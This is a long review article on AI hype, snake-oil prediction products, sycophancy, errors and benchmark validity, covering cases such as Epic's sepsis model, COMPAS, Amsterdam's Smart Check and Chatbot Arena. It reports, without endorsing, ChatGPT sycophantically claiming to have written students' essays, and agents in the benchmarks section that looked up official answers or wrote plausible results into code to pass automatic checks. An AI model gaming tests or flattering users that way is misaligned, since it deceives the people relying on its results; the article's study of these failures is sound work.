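# Recent research on AI hype, snake-oil products, sycophancy and errors in deployed AI systems

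## What counts as hype, snake oil, sycophancy and error

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to computer systems that do things people associate with human thought, such as answering questions, recognising faces or forecasting who will repay a loan. More than a billion people now use them, and companies sell them for almost every kind of work. Critical research on these systems deals mostly with four problems: public claims that go beyond the evidence, products that cannot do what their sellers promise, chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, and mistakes by systems already in use.

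In late 2026 the best AI systems prove major theorems, some of which had been open for decades, and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person days. Many run as agents, meaning they take a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, until the task is complete. These abilities exist alongside the failures described below, sometimes in the same product, so a general verdict that AI works or doesn't work is of little use.

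### The four terms

AI hype means public claims about AI that go beyond the evidence offered for them. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, and advertised that it could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and write scientific code. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna, recounts how scientists then traded examples of its fabrications, including fake citations, and the public demonstration lasted three days. The book defines hype by its effect on the buyer, who feels that he must get in early or miss out. A definition based on evidence is easier to check, and it also covers exaggerated warnings and dismissals, which do not sell anything.

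AI snake oil is an AI product that does not work, and perhaps cannot work, as its seller says. The phrase comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor. *AI Snake Oil*, an interview with the two (Hendrix, 2024), describes the original snake oil as a remedy in which US investigators found mineral oil, red pepper and turpentine but no snake. Their book, also titled *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), made the term popular and gives hiring software as a modern example. The software's makers claim it can judge how warm, open or kind an applicant is from a thirty-second video, but they have released no verifiable evidence that it works. Snake oil is a more serious charge than hype, because a seller can also exaggerate the merits of a good product.

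Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, defer to or flatter the user when the facts or the situation call for something else. Researchers call it social sycophancy when it concerns the user's own conduct or self-image. Bender and Hanna describe a likely example of the factual kind, though they use it to make a different point. In May 2023, a professor at Texas A&M University suspected his students of using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write their essays. He pasted the essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT had no means of checking but answered yes, and he gave the whole class incomplete grades. The answer matched his suspicion, but one exchange cannot show that a tendency to agree caused it. Testing that would require giving the model the same essays with the suspicion removed or reversed.

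Error is the simplest of the four. The reviewer in Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* searched Google for non-water oceans in the solar system, and the AI summary suggested Enceladus, a moon of Saturn known for its saltwater ocean. When a language model presents a false statement or an invented source as fact, this is usually called hallucination. Every tool makes some errors, so we can learn little from a single one without knowing how often they occur and what harm they do.

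The Texas case shows how these problems can combine. Marketing had presented chatbots as able to answer questions on any topic. The professor used one for a job it could not do, its answer matched what he already believed, and he had no independent way to check it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article by Bender (2026), describes a scheme by Raji and colleagues that fits this sequence. The scheme sorts documented AI failures into failures of conception (the task is impossible), engineering, deployment and communication (sellers falsify or overstate what the system does). Bender thinks communication failures make all the others more dangerous. Buyers often cannot find out whether a system works. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant on a program's advice never learns how that applicant would have done the job.

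### What "it works" can mean

Much of the disagreement over AI comes from people using the same two words for four different claims. One example is a program that listens to a medical consultation and writes the doctor's notes.

One good note is enough to show that the program can do the task at all, provided someone has checked it against the recording and disclosed how many attempts it took and how much a person helped. For some purposes, one success is enough. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, so it does not matter if the system failed on the previous forty tries.

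Saying that an AI medical scribe is reliable is a claim about how often it writes accurate notes. The scribe must be tested on many consultations like those in actual use, including some with patients who have strong accents and doctors who mumble. The tests must also run the same recording repeatedly and count how many notes contain an invented symptom. An average score can hide the worst cases. Narayanan and Kapoor now run a research programme on the gap between what AI systems can do and how reliably they do it.

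A reliable program may still not help doctors if checking its notes takes as long as writing them. Evidence that it helps comes from comparing doctors who have the tool with similar doctors who do not, ideally with random assignment and direct measurement of time and accuracy. Asking doctors whether they feel faster is a weaker test.

Finally, the hospital may buy the program to treat more patients at lower cost with fewer mistakes. Showing that it does so requires comparing the hospital's own results with a baseline (what would have happened under the old practice or a cheaper fix). Those results must include the effects on patients, who did not choose the tool. An institution can fail to get these benefits even when the system's outputs are statistically sound. Vij's *Navigating the AI Hype* retells an example from Narayanan and Kapoor's book, in which a model of pneumonia outcomes rated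 patients with asthma as lower-risk, which would have meant sending them home early. If hospitals had been giving those patients quicker and more intensive care, their records would show good outcomes, and a hospital that acted on the forecast would have withdrawn the care that produced them.

Critics can misjudge a system's reliability from a single example as easily as vendors can. One polished demonstration by a company doesn't establish how reliable a system is, and neither does one absurd answer found by a journalist.

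### Predictive and generative AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the term "AI" is too broad, as "vehicle" would be if it were the only word for transport. People would argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, half of them thinking of bicycles and half of lorries, and fraudsters would do well. Narayanan and Kapoor's main remedy is to separate two types of AI.

Predictive AI forecasts what a person will do, or what will happen to them, to guide a decision about them. A developer collects records of past cases with known outcomes, such as defendants who did or did not reoffend, and fits a formula that links the recorded traits to the outcome. The formula then scores each new person. Courts, employers, insurers and welfare agencies use such scores. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most snake oil is predictive AI, because human lives are inherently hard to predict.

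Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content. In Princeton Engineering's interview *AI Snake Oil*, Kapoor says it is improving at a very impressive rate each year, while predictive AI relies on decades-old tools. The distinction is useful, but the categories can overlap. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank job applicants is using a generative system for prediction, and advances in writing and coding do not make the applicants' futures easier to predict.

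### How developers train a language model

Chatbots and most agents are built on a language model, a very large set of numbers used to predict what text is likely to follow any given passage. Developers set those numbers in two stages.

Pretraining starts with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 50 per cent and about 4.6 when *p* is 1 per cent. The program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection.

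That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. Science News quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as writing that "there is no source of truth during training". Vij reports from the book that removing every falsehood from the text would not fix this. A model trained on thousands of correct birth dates learns what a birth date looks like, and can still give a plausible but wrong one for an obscure person. The Science News reviewer attributes the Enceladus mistake to this. That may be right, but Google's summaries also draw on search results, and pages about oceans are mostly about water, so the search could equally be at fault.

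A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and makes a poor assistant, so developers turn it into a better one through post-training. They train it on example conversations, then have people or other models compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers commonly use these choices to train a second model to predict which answer a judge would prefer, and they adjust the language model towards answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the judges are human. If the judges prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement, which is one suspected cause of sycophancy.

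Developers also post-train recent models on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Training in those fields has a source of truth, which qualifies the remark from 2024. Errors can also enter through the scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools that the finished product adds around the model to let it search, run programs and act as an agent.

### How hype spreads

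*Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, a post in the book authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, includes an outline of the book that attributes hype jointly to companies, researchers and journalists, each with their own reasons.

Companies don't have to submit their claims to peer review. Investors and customers seldom inspect those claims closely, according to AI as Normal Technology's *A sneak peek into the book*, Narayanan and Kapoor's preview from around 2022. The label "AI" helps sell a product even when people do the work behind the scenes. Bender gives the example of Amazon's "just walk out" shops, whose automatic checkout depended on workers in India. The money at stake is large. Bender and Hanna put venture capital investment in AI and machine-learning companies at $27.1 billion in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half the total for that quarter.

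Researchers gain from striking results, and weak checking lets many of them go unchallenged. The preview cites a review of 400 papers from leading AI conferences in which none documented its methods fully enough for an independent team to verify the work. It also reports that careless adoption of AI methods has caused errors in at least 17 other scientific fields. Boulter (2026), in *Review of AI Snake Oil*, says the book warns that universities and their researchers have growing incentives to drive "engagement", and so risk overstating their findings.

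News organisations with shrunken budgets can cheaply rewrite a press release, add a quotation and publish it. In the Princeton Engineering interview, Kapoor complains about articles that illustrate "glorified Excel spreadsheets" with pictures of the Terminator. Frightening stories attract readers just as hopeful ones do. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of the excitement over chatbots, examines the posts and blogs of prominent technology figures alongside company websites and the *New York Times*. The press then interviews these figures as experts.

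Audiences are receptive for reasons that predate these firms. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Bender's explanation for such reactions is that people understand language by working out what the speaker must have meant, and so imagine a mind behind the words even when there is none.

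Institutions also want what the sellers offer. Narayanan told TIME to look at the demand for false claims before the supply, and he gave hiring as an example in his interview with Hendrix. An HR department with a thousand applications needs a shortlist, and software that is little better than an "elaborate random number generator" still produces one and gives the department a way to justify it.

The evidence for this account is uneven. Reviews of published papers support the charge against researchers, while the charges against companies and the press rely on arguments about incentives and telling examples. None of these works measures how much each group contributes. The preview also cites the public's readiness to believe in human-level AI within ten years as a sign of "warped understanding", but that belief no longer looks foolish now that AI systems are proving major theorems.

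### Where the critics part ways

Narayanan and Kapoor want to separate AI that works from AI that does not. They call themselves enthusiastic users of generative AI and expect it to help most people who work with information. They have since renamed their *AI Snake Oil* newsletter and turned to the technology's longer-term effects.

Bender and Hanna would drop the word "AI" altogether because they consider it a marketing term. They prefer to speak of automation and ask exactly what a system automates: decisions, classification, recommendation, transcription and translation, or the generation of text and images. They argue that a fluent chatbot makes people more willing to trust an unrelated program that allots welfare benefits, since both seem to run on the same "intelligence". But they accept some tools, such as spell-checkers and software that marks the parts of an X-ray a radiologist should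 examine most closely.

The warning about borrowed credit holds up well and is similar to the "vehicle" analogy, but other parts of the position are weaker. Bender maintains that the systems sold as AI are all separate and purpose-built. That is true of a credit-scoring formula and a protein-folding program, but a single language model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. Bender and Hanna also largely dismissed as hype the idea that AI was about to do science, and the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that dismissal. The origin of a label also doesn't determine whether a product that carries it works.

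Another objection is that this kind of sorting misses the point. In the New Republic review *AI Scams Are the Point*, the reviewer grants that Narayanan and Kapoor deflate hype well but faults them for neglecting who controls AI and to what ends. Narayanan and Kapoor blame failing institutions for the demand for snake oil. The reviewer argues that police forces, border agencies and armies may be working as intended when they buy systems for surveillance and control, and may want those systems whether or not they are accurate. If so, making these buyers better informed would change nothing. The reviewer also objects that the book barely covers the military's role in the history of AI, such as the US Navy's funding of an early neural network in 1958. Ali Alkhatib, whose essay Bender discusses, goes further and defines AI as an ideological project that shifts authority away from individuals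 towards centralised power.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this objection, because their book also covers AI that does harm by working well, such as face recognition used for mass surveillance. The objection is still valid, since no accuracy figure can show that a police force should have a tool. It goes too far only if it implies that accuracy matters little to the people the tool is used on. The New Republic itself repeats one of the book's examples: the Dutch prime minister and his entire cabinet resigned in 2021 after the authorities falsely accused 30,000 parents of fraud.

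## Products that predict what people will do, checked against outcomes

Narayanan still applies the charge of snake oil mainly to predictive AI, and he stressed in August 2026 that it largely does not extend to generative AI, according to *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Outsiders can check the predictions of predictive AI against what later happened to the people concerned, if they can get the records.

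### The case against predicting individuals

Narayanan and Kapoor make the argument in their book, and Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) set it out more formally in *Against Predictive Optimization*. The predictive AI they have in mind includes software that ranks college applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not a fixed test-score cutoff or software that imitates past admissions officers. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 predictive systems of this kind and examined eight closely. The eight include COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial, and HireVue, which scores job applicants. The developers typically promise accuracy, fairness and savings in staff time.

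A good prediction does not always lead to a good decision. A school's software may correctly predict that a student will leave, but extra tutoring won't help if the family is about to move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a judge sets a higher bail because of a risk score and this makes the defendant more likely to reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that many policy problems require only a prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only knowing whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have never come across a real policy problem like that. This may be slightly overstated, since warning someone of a treatable illness comes close to being one.

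The records rarely contain what the buyer wants to predict. Police files record arrests, so a score trained on them partly predicts where the police will look. ImpactPro, a program that selects patients for extra care, predicts medical costs in place of medical need, but people who struggle to get care have lower costs.

The records may also come from people unlike those being scored. Upstart, a lending company, can learn about default only from people who received a loan. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial score, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those records, so courts there detain too many people.

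People adapt to a score once it matters to them. One proposed rule for allocating kidneys favoured patients with the most years to gain from a transplant. Wang and colleagues point out that this would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, because kidney failure at a young age would have improved their chance of a transplant. When a system is opaque, people have to guess what it rewards. Murray reports in *How to spot real value in AI* that Narayanan has described experiments on video-interview software in which adding a bookshelf to the background or removing a pair of glasses produced "radically different scores".

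Sellers often defend these products by saying that a human makes the final decision. Kapoor told Princeton Alumni Weekly that these overseers are often "just showpieces" who rarely challenge the software and have no real power to do so. A proper appeals process would help, but it needs staff, and reducing staff was one of the reasons to buy the product.

Fairness also has a mathematical limit. Suppose two groups reoffend at different rates, and a score of 30 per cent means a 30 per cent risk in both. Unless the score predicts perfectly, people who would not have reoffended will face a higher chance of a false alarm in one group than in the other. A developer therefore has to choose between scores that mean the same thing in both groups and equal rates of false alarms.

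Wang and colleagues conclude that all such systems are illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise. *AI cannot predict the future*, a post in the book authors' newsletter, adds a rubric of 27 questions for testing a seller's claims. The objections are worth raising about any product, but the general verdict needs more support. Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases for severity and reach, not at random, and had only partial or circumstantial evidence for some of the flaws. Finding out whether a particular product fails requires data on outcomes.

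### How much of a life anyone can foresee

The most basic objection is that much of what happens to people cannot be predicted by any method. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this with an open competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. They used a study that has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around the year 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, gathered through interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the household had been evicted. They then had to predict the same outcomes for the other half, which the organisers had withheld. A total of 160 teams submitted valid entries.

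The organisers scored each entry with

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is what happened to a family, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average among the training families. A perfect entry scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everyone scores about 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

The organisers also built a simple regression from four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or a close equivalent, measured at age nine. The regression predicted almost as well as the winning entries and better than many others. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

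Because 160 teams took part, one weak analyst can't explain the result. But the result covers only six outcomes in one group of families, as Salganik and colleagues acknowledge. The teams had no genetic or geographic data, and about 2,100 training families is a small number for machine learning.

R² can make a useful forecast of a rare event look worthless. Suppose that 6 per cent of families face eviction, and that a model flags one family in twenty, with the flagged families having a 30 per cent risk. The R² would be only about 0.05, yet a housing charity would still find the list useful. The comparison with the four-variable formula is therefore more damaging than the R², at least for sellers of complicated models.

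Wang and colleagues cite Dressel and Farid's finding that COMPAS predicted no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. COMPAS had access to 137 features of each defendant, but a simple formula that used two of them predicted nearly as well.

Judges and short formulas are better comparisons for pretrial tools than the coin flip Narayanan uses. In Murray's report, he says the tools are less than 70 per cent accurate at best, "only slightly more accurate than the flip of a coin". But if 20 per cent of released defendants reoffend, someone who predicts that nobody will is right 80 per cent of the time, without helping the court identify who will reoffend.

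### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs and kills many hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, sold a model that gave each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and got 0.63.

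The effect on a ward is easier to see by counting alerts. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list the figures from the Michigan test. Patients developed sepsis in 6.6 per cent of stays. The model flagged 33 per cent of those stays (its sensitivity) and also flagged 17 per cent of the stays without sepsis (its false-alarm rate). For 1,000 stays, this means:

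- 66 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 22 of them and misses 44.
- 934 patients do not, and the model flags 159 of them.
- Staff therefore receive alerts for 181 patients, of whom 22 have or will get sepsis.

Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients are true cases, so about seven alerts in eight are false. In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the condition, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

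*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *f* is only about half of *s*, but patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by fourteen to one.

Doctors also already knew about some of the sepsis cases that the model correctly flagged. Of the 6,971 hospital stays it flagged at Michigan, only 183, or about one in 38, involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses and reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but a higher threshold could not have caught any of the two-thirds of sepsis cases that the model was already missing.

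### Data leakage

One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over how to define the onset and timing of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor is another possible cause. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can do well in a test by detecting the doctors' suspicion, but then gives them little new information on the ward.

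This resembles data leakage. Developers normally train a model on some records and test it on others held out from training. Leakage occurs when training uses information from the test records, or information that nobody would have when making the prediction. For example, the same patient may appear in both sets, or the developer may fill in missing values with averages that include the test records. An input may also be a consequence of the outcome, such as a cancer drug used to predict a cancer diagnosis. Leakage raises the test score without improving the product. Tests of agents have the same problem when the agents can access the answers.

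In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields and counted 294 affected papers. They also corrected the errors in studies where complex models had seemed to forecast civil wars far better than older statistical methods, and the advantage largely disappeared. Because they gathered known failures, their count does not show what share of all papers have leakage, but it is still a strong reason for buyers not to rely on a seller's own test.

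### What newer hospital tests found

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the old model at every site. For patients it correctly flagged, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, depending on the site.

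Most alerts were still false. When the threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland the AUROC was an excellent 0.92, but fewer than 2 per cent of all patients had sepsis, so four in five flagged patients did not have it.

Checking four to eight patients to find one case may be a good use of a nurse's time. Staff have much more work if they respond to every score above the threshold, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would then evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours, and they recommend silencing repeat alerts. They measured accuracy, so it is still unknown whether patients did better. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

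Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares the AUROC that Epic reported with the pooled AUROC for the five tools with more than one study.

| Epic tool | Epic's figure | Outside studies, pooled | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
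| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The deterioration tool, which warns that a patient on an ordinary ward may soon need intensive care or die, performed as well as Epic said it would. The readmission tool fell only slightly short, and some of its studies covered unusual groups, such as patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. The other three fell well short. Results also varied widely between sites. In one study of nine hospitals, the first sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a national average is a poor guide to how well a tool will work at the hospital buying it.

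A model can also perform well outside the health system that developed it. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency-department encounters at another health system, Summa Health, and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960.

These results suggest that Epic's original failure was one of engineering, although Wang and colleagues treat it as an example of the limits to prediction. Epic changed the inputs, the method and the fit to each hospital, and the ranking of patients improved a great deal. Given that improvement, Narayanan's remark to Princeton Alumni Weekly that predictive AI has seen "virtually no improvement in the last 100 years" is too sweeping. However, sepsis develops in the body over hours or days, and the hospital measures it constantly. There is far less to measure for a crime that someone may commit within two years, so the progress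 on sepsis is weak evidence that better engineering would fix a court's risk score.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran an early-warning system that scored public school students on their risk of dropping out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. The system accurately sorted students by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the evidence could not rule out that it had no effect.

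One likely reason is that schools received no guidance on how to act on the predictions, a gap noted in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). A teacher who learns that a student is at high risk, which the teacher often knew already, still needs money, time and an effective way to help.

Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that the state needed individual scores. Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, and at-risk students are concentrated in particular schools and districts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts predict dropout just as reliably and give officials a clearer way to act, since the state can send money or training to a school. Perdomo and colleagues say this would be true even if the individual predictions were highly accurate and schools had effective ways to help.

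The evidence from Wisconsin therefore supports the objection that good predictions need not lead to good decisions, but not the idea that dropping out is unpredictable. The case for scoring schools instead of students depends on inequality between schools, so individual scores would add more where struggling students were spread evenly across them.

### The comparison with human judges

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Inzlicht argues that predictive AI should be compared with how people make the same decisions now, because someone still has to decide who gets parole or the last intensive-care bed. Critics can make any system look bad by listing its mistakes, but he argues that human judgement is also inconsistent and biased, and harder to repair. He cites decades of research in which simple scoring rules beat unstructured judgement, including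 job interviews, which managers trust heavily.

Inzlicht's best example is ImpactPro, which Wang and colleagues list as a failure. Researchers found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used costs to estimate need. They reformulated the algorithm and removed most of the bias, and Inzlicht doubts that anyone could do the same with a biased doctor. But the fix required giving outsiders access to the data, which sellers often prevent.

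Bail decisions provide the strongest evidence for this reply. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on records of arrests in New York City and compared its choices with those of judges. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, but courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, use the model to choose which of them to jail until it matched the jailing rate of stricter judges, and compare the results. In one simulation, following the model would have cut crime (including missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

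This result is serious evidence against the claim that prediction is useless, and a tool can beat judges even if it is wrong about many individuals. But the result comes from a simulation, using a model that researchers built. Real judges would overrule some of the recommendations, and they may care about things the model does not predict, such as the effect of jail on a defendant's children. A vendor cannot use the result as evidence that a different product works in a different court.

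The reply succeeds when someone has compared the product with current practice on the same cases, using an outcome that matters to the people affected. The comparison should also include a short formula. Inzlicht's own example of an algorithm is a weighted score for graduate applicants that anyone could calculate by hand, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which such formulas did about as well as machine learning across a range of tasks. Much of Inzlicht's evidence therefore supports structured rules, which an institution can adopt without buying anything.

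Inzlicht has a stronger objection to lotteries, which Narayanan and Kapoor suggest as an alternative to some predictions. Drawing lots for parole would ignore real information about risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor propose a lottery only after an initial selection, as Inzlicht acknowledges in a footnote. If nobody can tell the remaining candidates apart, drawing lots loses little information and is hard to game.

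Amsterdam built a system with unusual care and compared it with current practice. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) traces the history of Smart Check, a model meant to replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of such investigations. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type whose workings people could inspect. They limited it to 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age.

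The first version was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team reweighted the past cases used in training until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model now seemed better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look, with a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy.

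The city then tested Smart Check on real applications, from April to July 2023 according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. Officials ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and caseworkers reviewed the same ones. Smart Check was meant to flag fewer people, but it flagged more. It was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

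A few months of applications is a small sample for comparing groups, and the project's manager wanted about another year of testing. The accuracy result is still a warning about internal tests, since this one came from a public body that wanted to know the truth. The city was also exceptionally open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how officials ran the reporters' own analysis code on the confidential records. Amsterdam ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

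After abandoning Smart Check, Amsterdam returned the applications to its caseworkers. The city had tested the caseworkers for bias while developing the model and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said that abandoning it was "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

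## Benchmark scores and repeated runs

Unlike predictive products, language models and agents do thousands of jobs, so developers mostly support their claims with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right.

GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems, is a simple example of a benchmark. A tester sends the model each problem with some instructions. A program then extracts the final number from the reply and compares it with an answer key. The score is the percentage of matches.

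A high score on a mathematics benchmark is good evidence that a model reasons well about mathematics only if the problems represent mathematical reasoning, the answer key is correct, and the model did not see the answers in training. The published score must also not be the luckiest of many, with the rest left unpublished, and rival models must have been tested with equally suitable instructions and software. Researchers have found prominent benchmarks that break each of these conditions.

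### Tasks that stand in for an ability

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) assessed it in 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

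Most papers (78 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

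One of Bean and colleagues' examples is the AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME questions does not predict how it would do with larger numbers. A benchmark can also unintentionally measure other skills. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a structured format, and a model that knows the answer can lose the mark by getting the format wrong. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but are less sure what it shows about general logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension.

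The lack of statistics matters most when scores are close. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is 4 percentage points for a model that scores 80 per cent on 100 tasks. A second model that scores 84 per cent may be no better, and might have scored lower than the first on a different 100 tasks of the same kind.

The review recorded what the papers reported, and a paper can justify a sound benchmark poorly, so the review does not show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. When two of the experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

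### Answers the system has already seen

Benchmark questions and answers often end up on the internet, where developers collect text for pretraining. A model can then repeat an answer it has memorised, which is called contamination. Reusing old questions makes this more likely, and about four in ten of the benchmarks in the review took material from earlier ones. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which models scored significantly lower on new problems written to resemble those in GSM8K. Benchmark developers usually guard against contamination by keeping some tasks secret.

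Agents can also look up the answers during the test. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on nine models 21,730 times across nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used a language model to search the agents' logs for odd behaviour. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, an agent had found the official answer, either in a copy of the dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face or in a research paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results into their code to pass the automatic checks.

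Through the logs, Kapoor and colleagues also found a human error in τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service desk. Its official software included a scaffold that showed the agent worked examples, and several of these were real test tasks. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results.

Eight cases would not change AssistantBench scores much. But Kapoor and colleagues manually checked only a sample of the logs the software flagged, so nobody knows how many cases the software missed.

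### The best of many private attempts

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts millions of votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. On the Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

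where *R* is a model's rating. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51 per cent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the rating of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

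Reporting only the highest rating among several versions of a model can inflate the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured rating differs from the true one by chance, depending on who voted and what they asked, and the highest of several will usually have benefited from good luck. Singh and colleagues showed this chance variation by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

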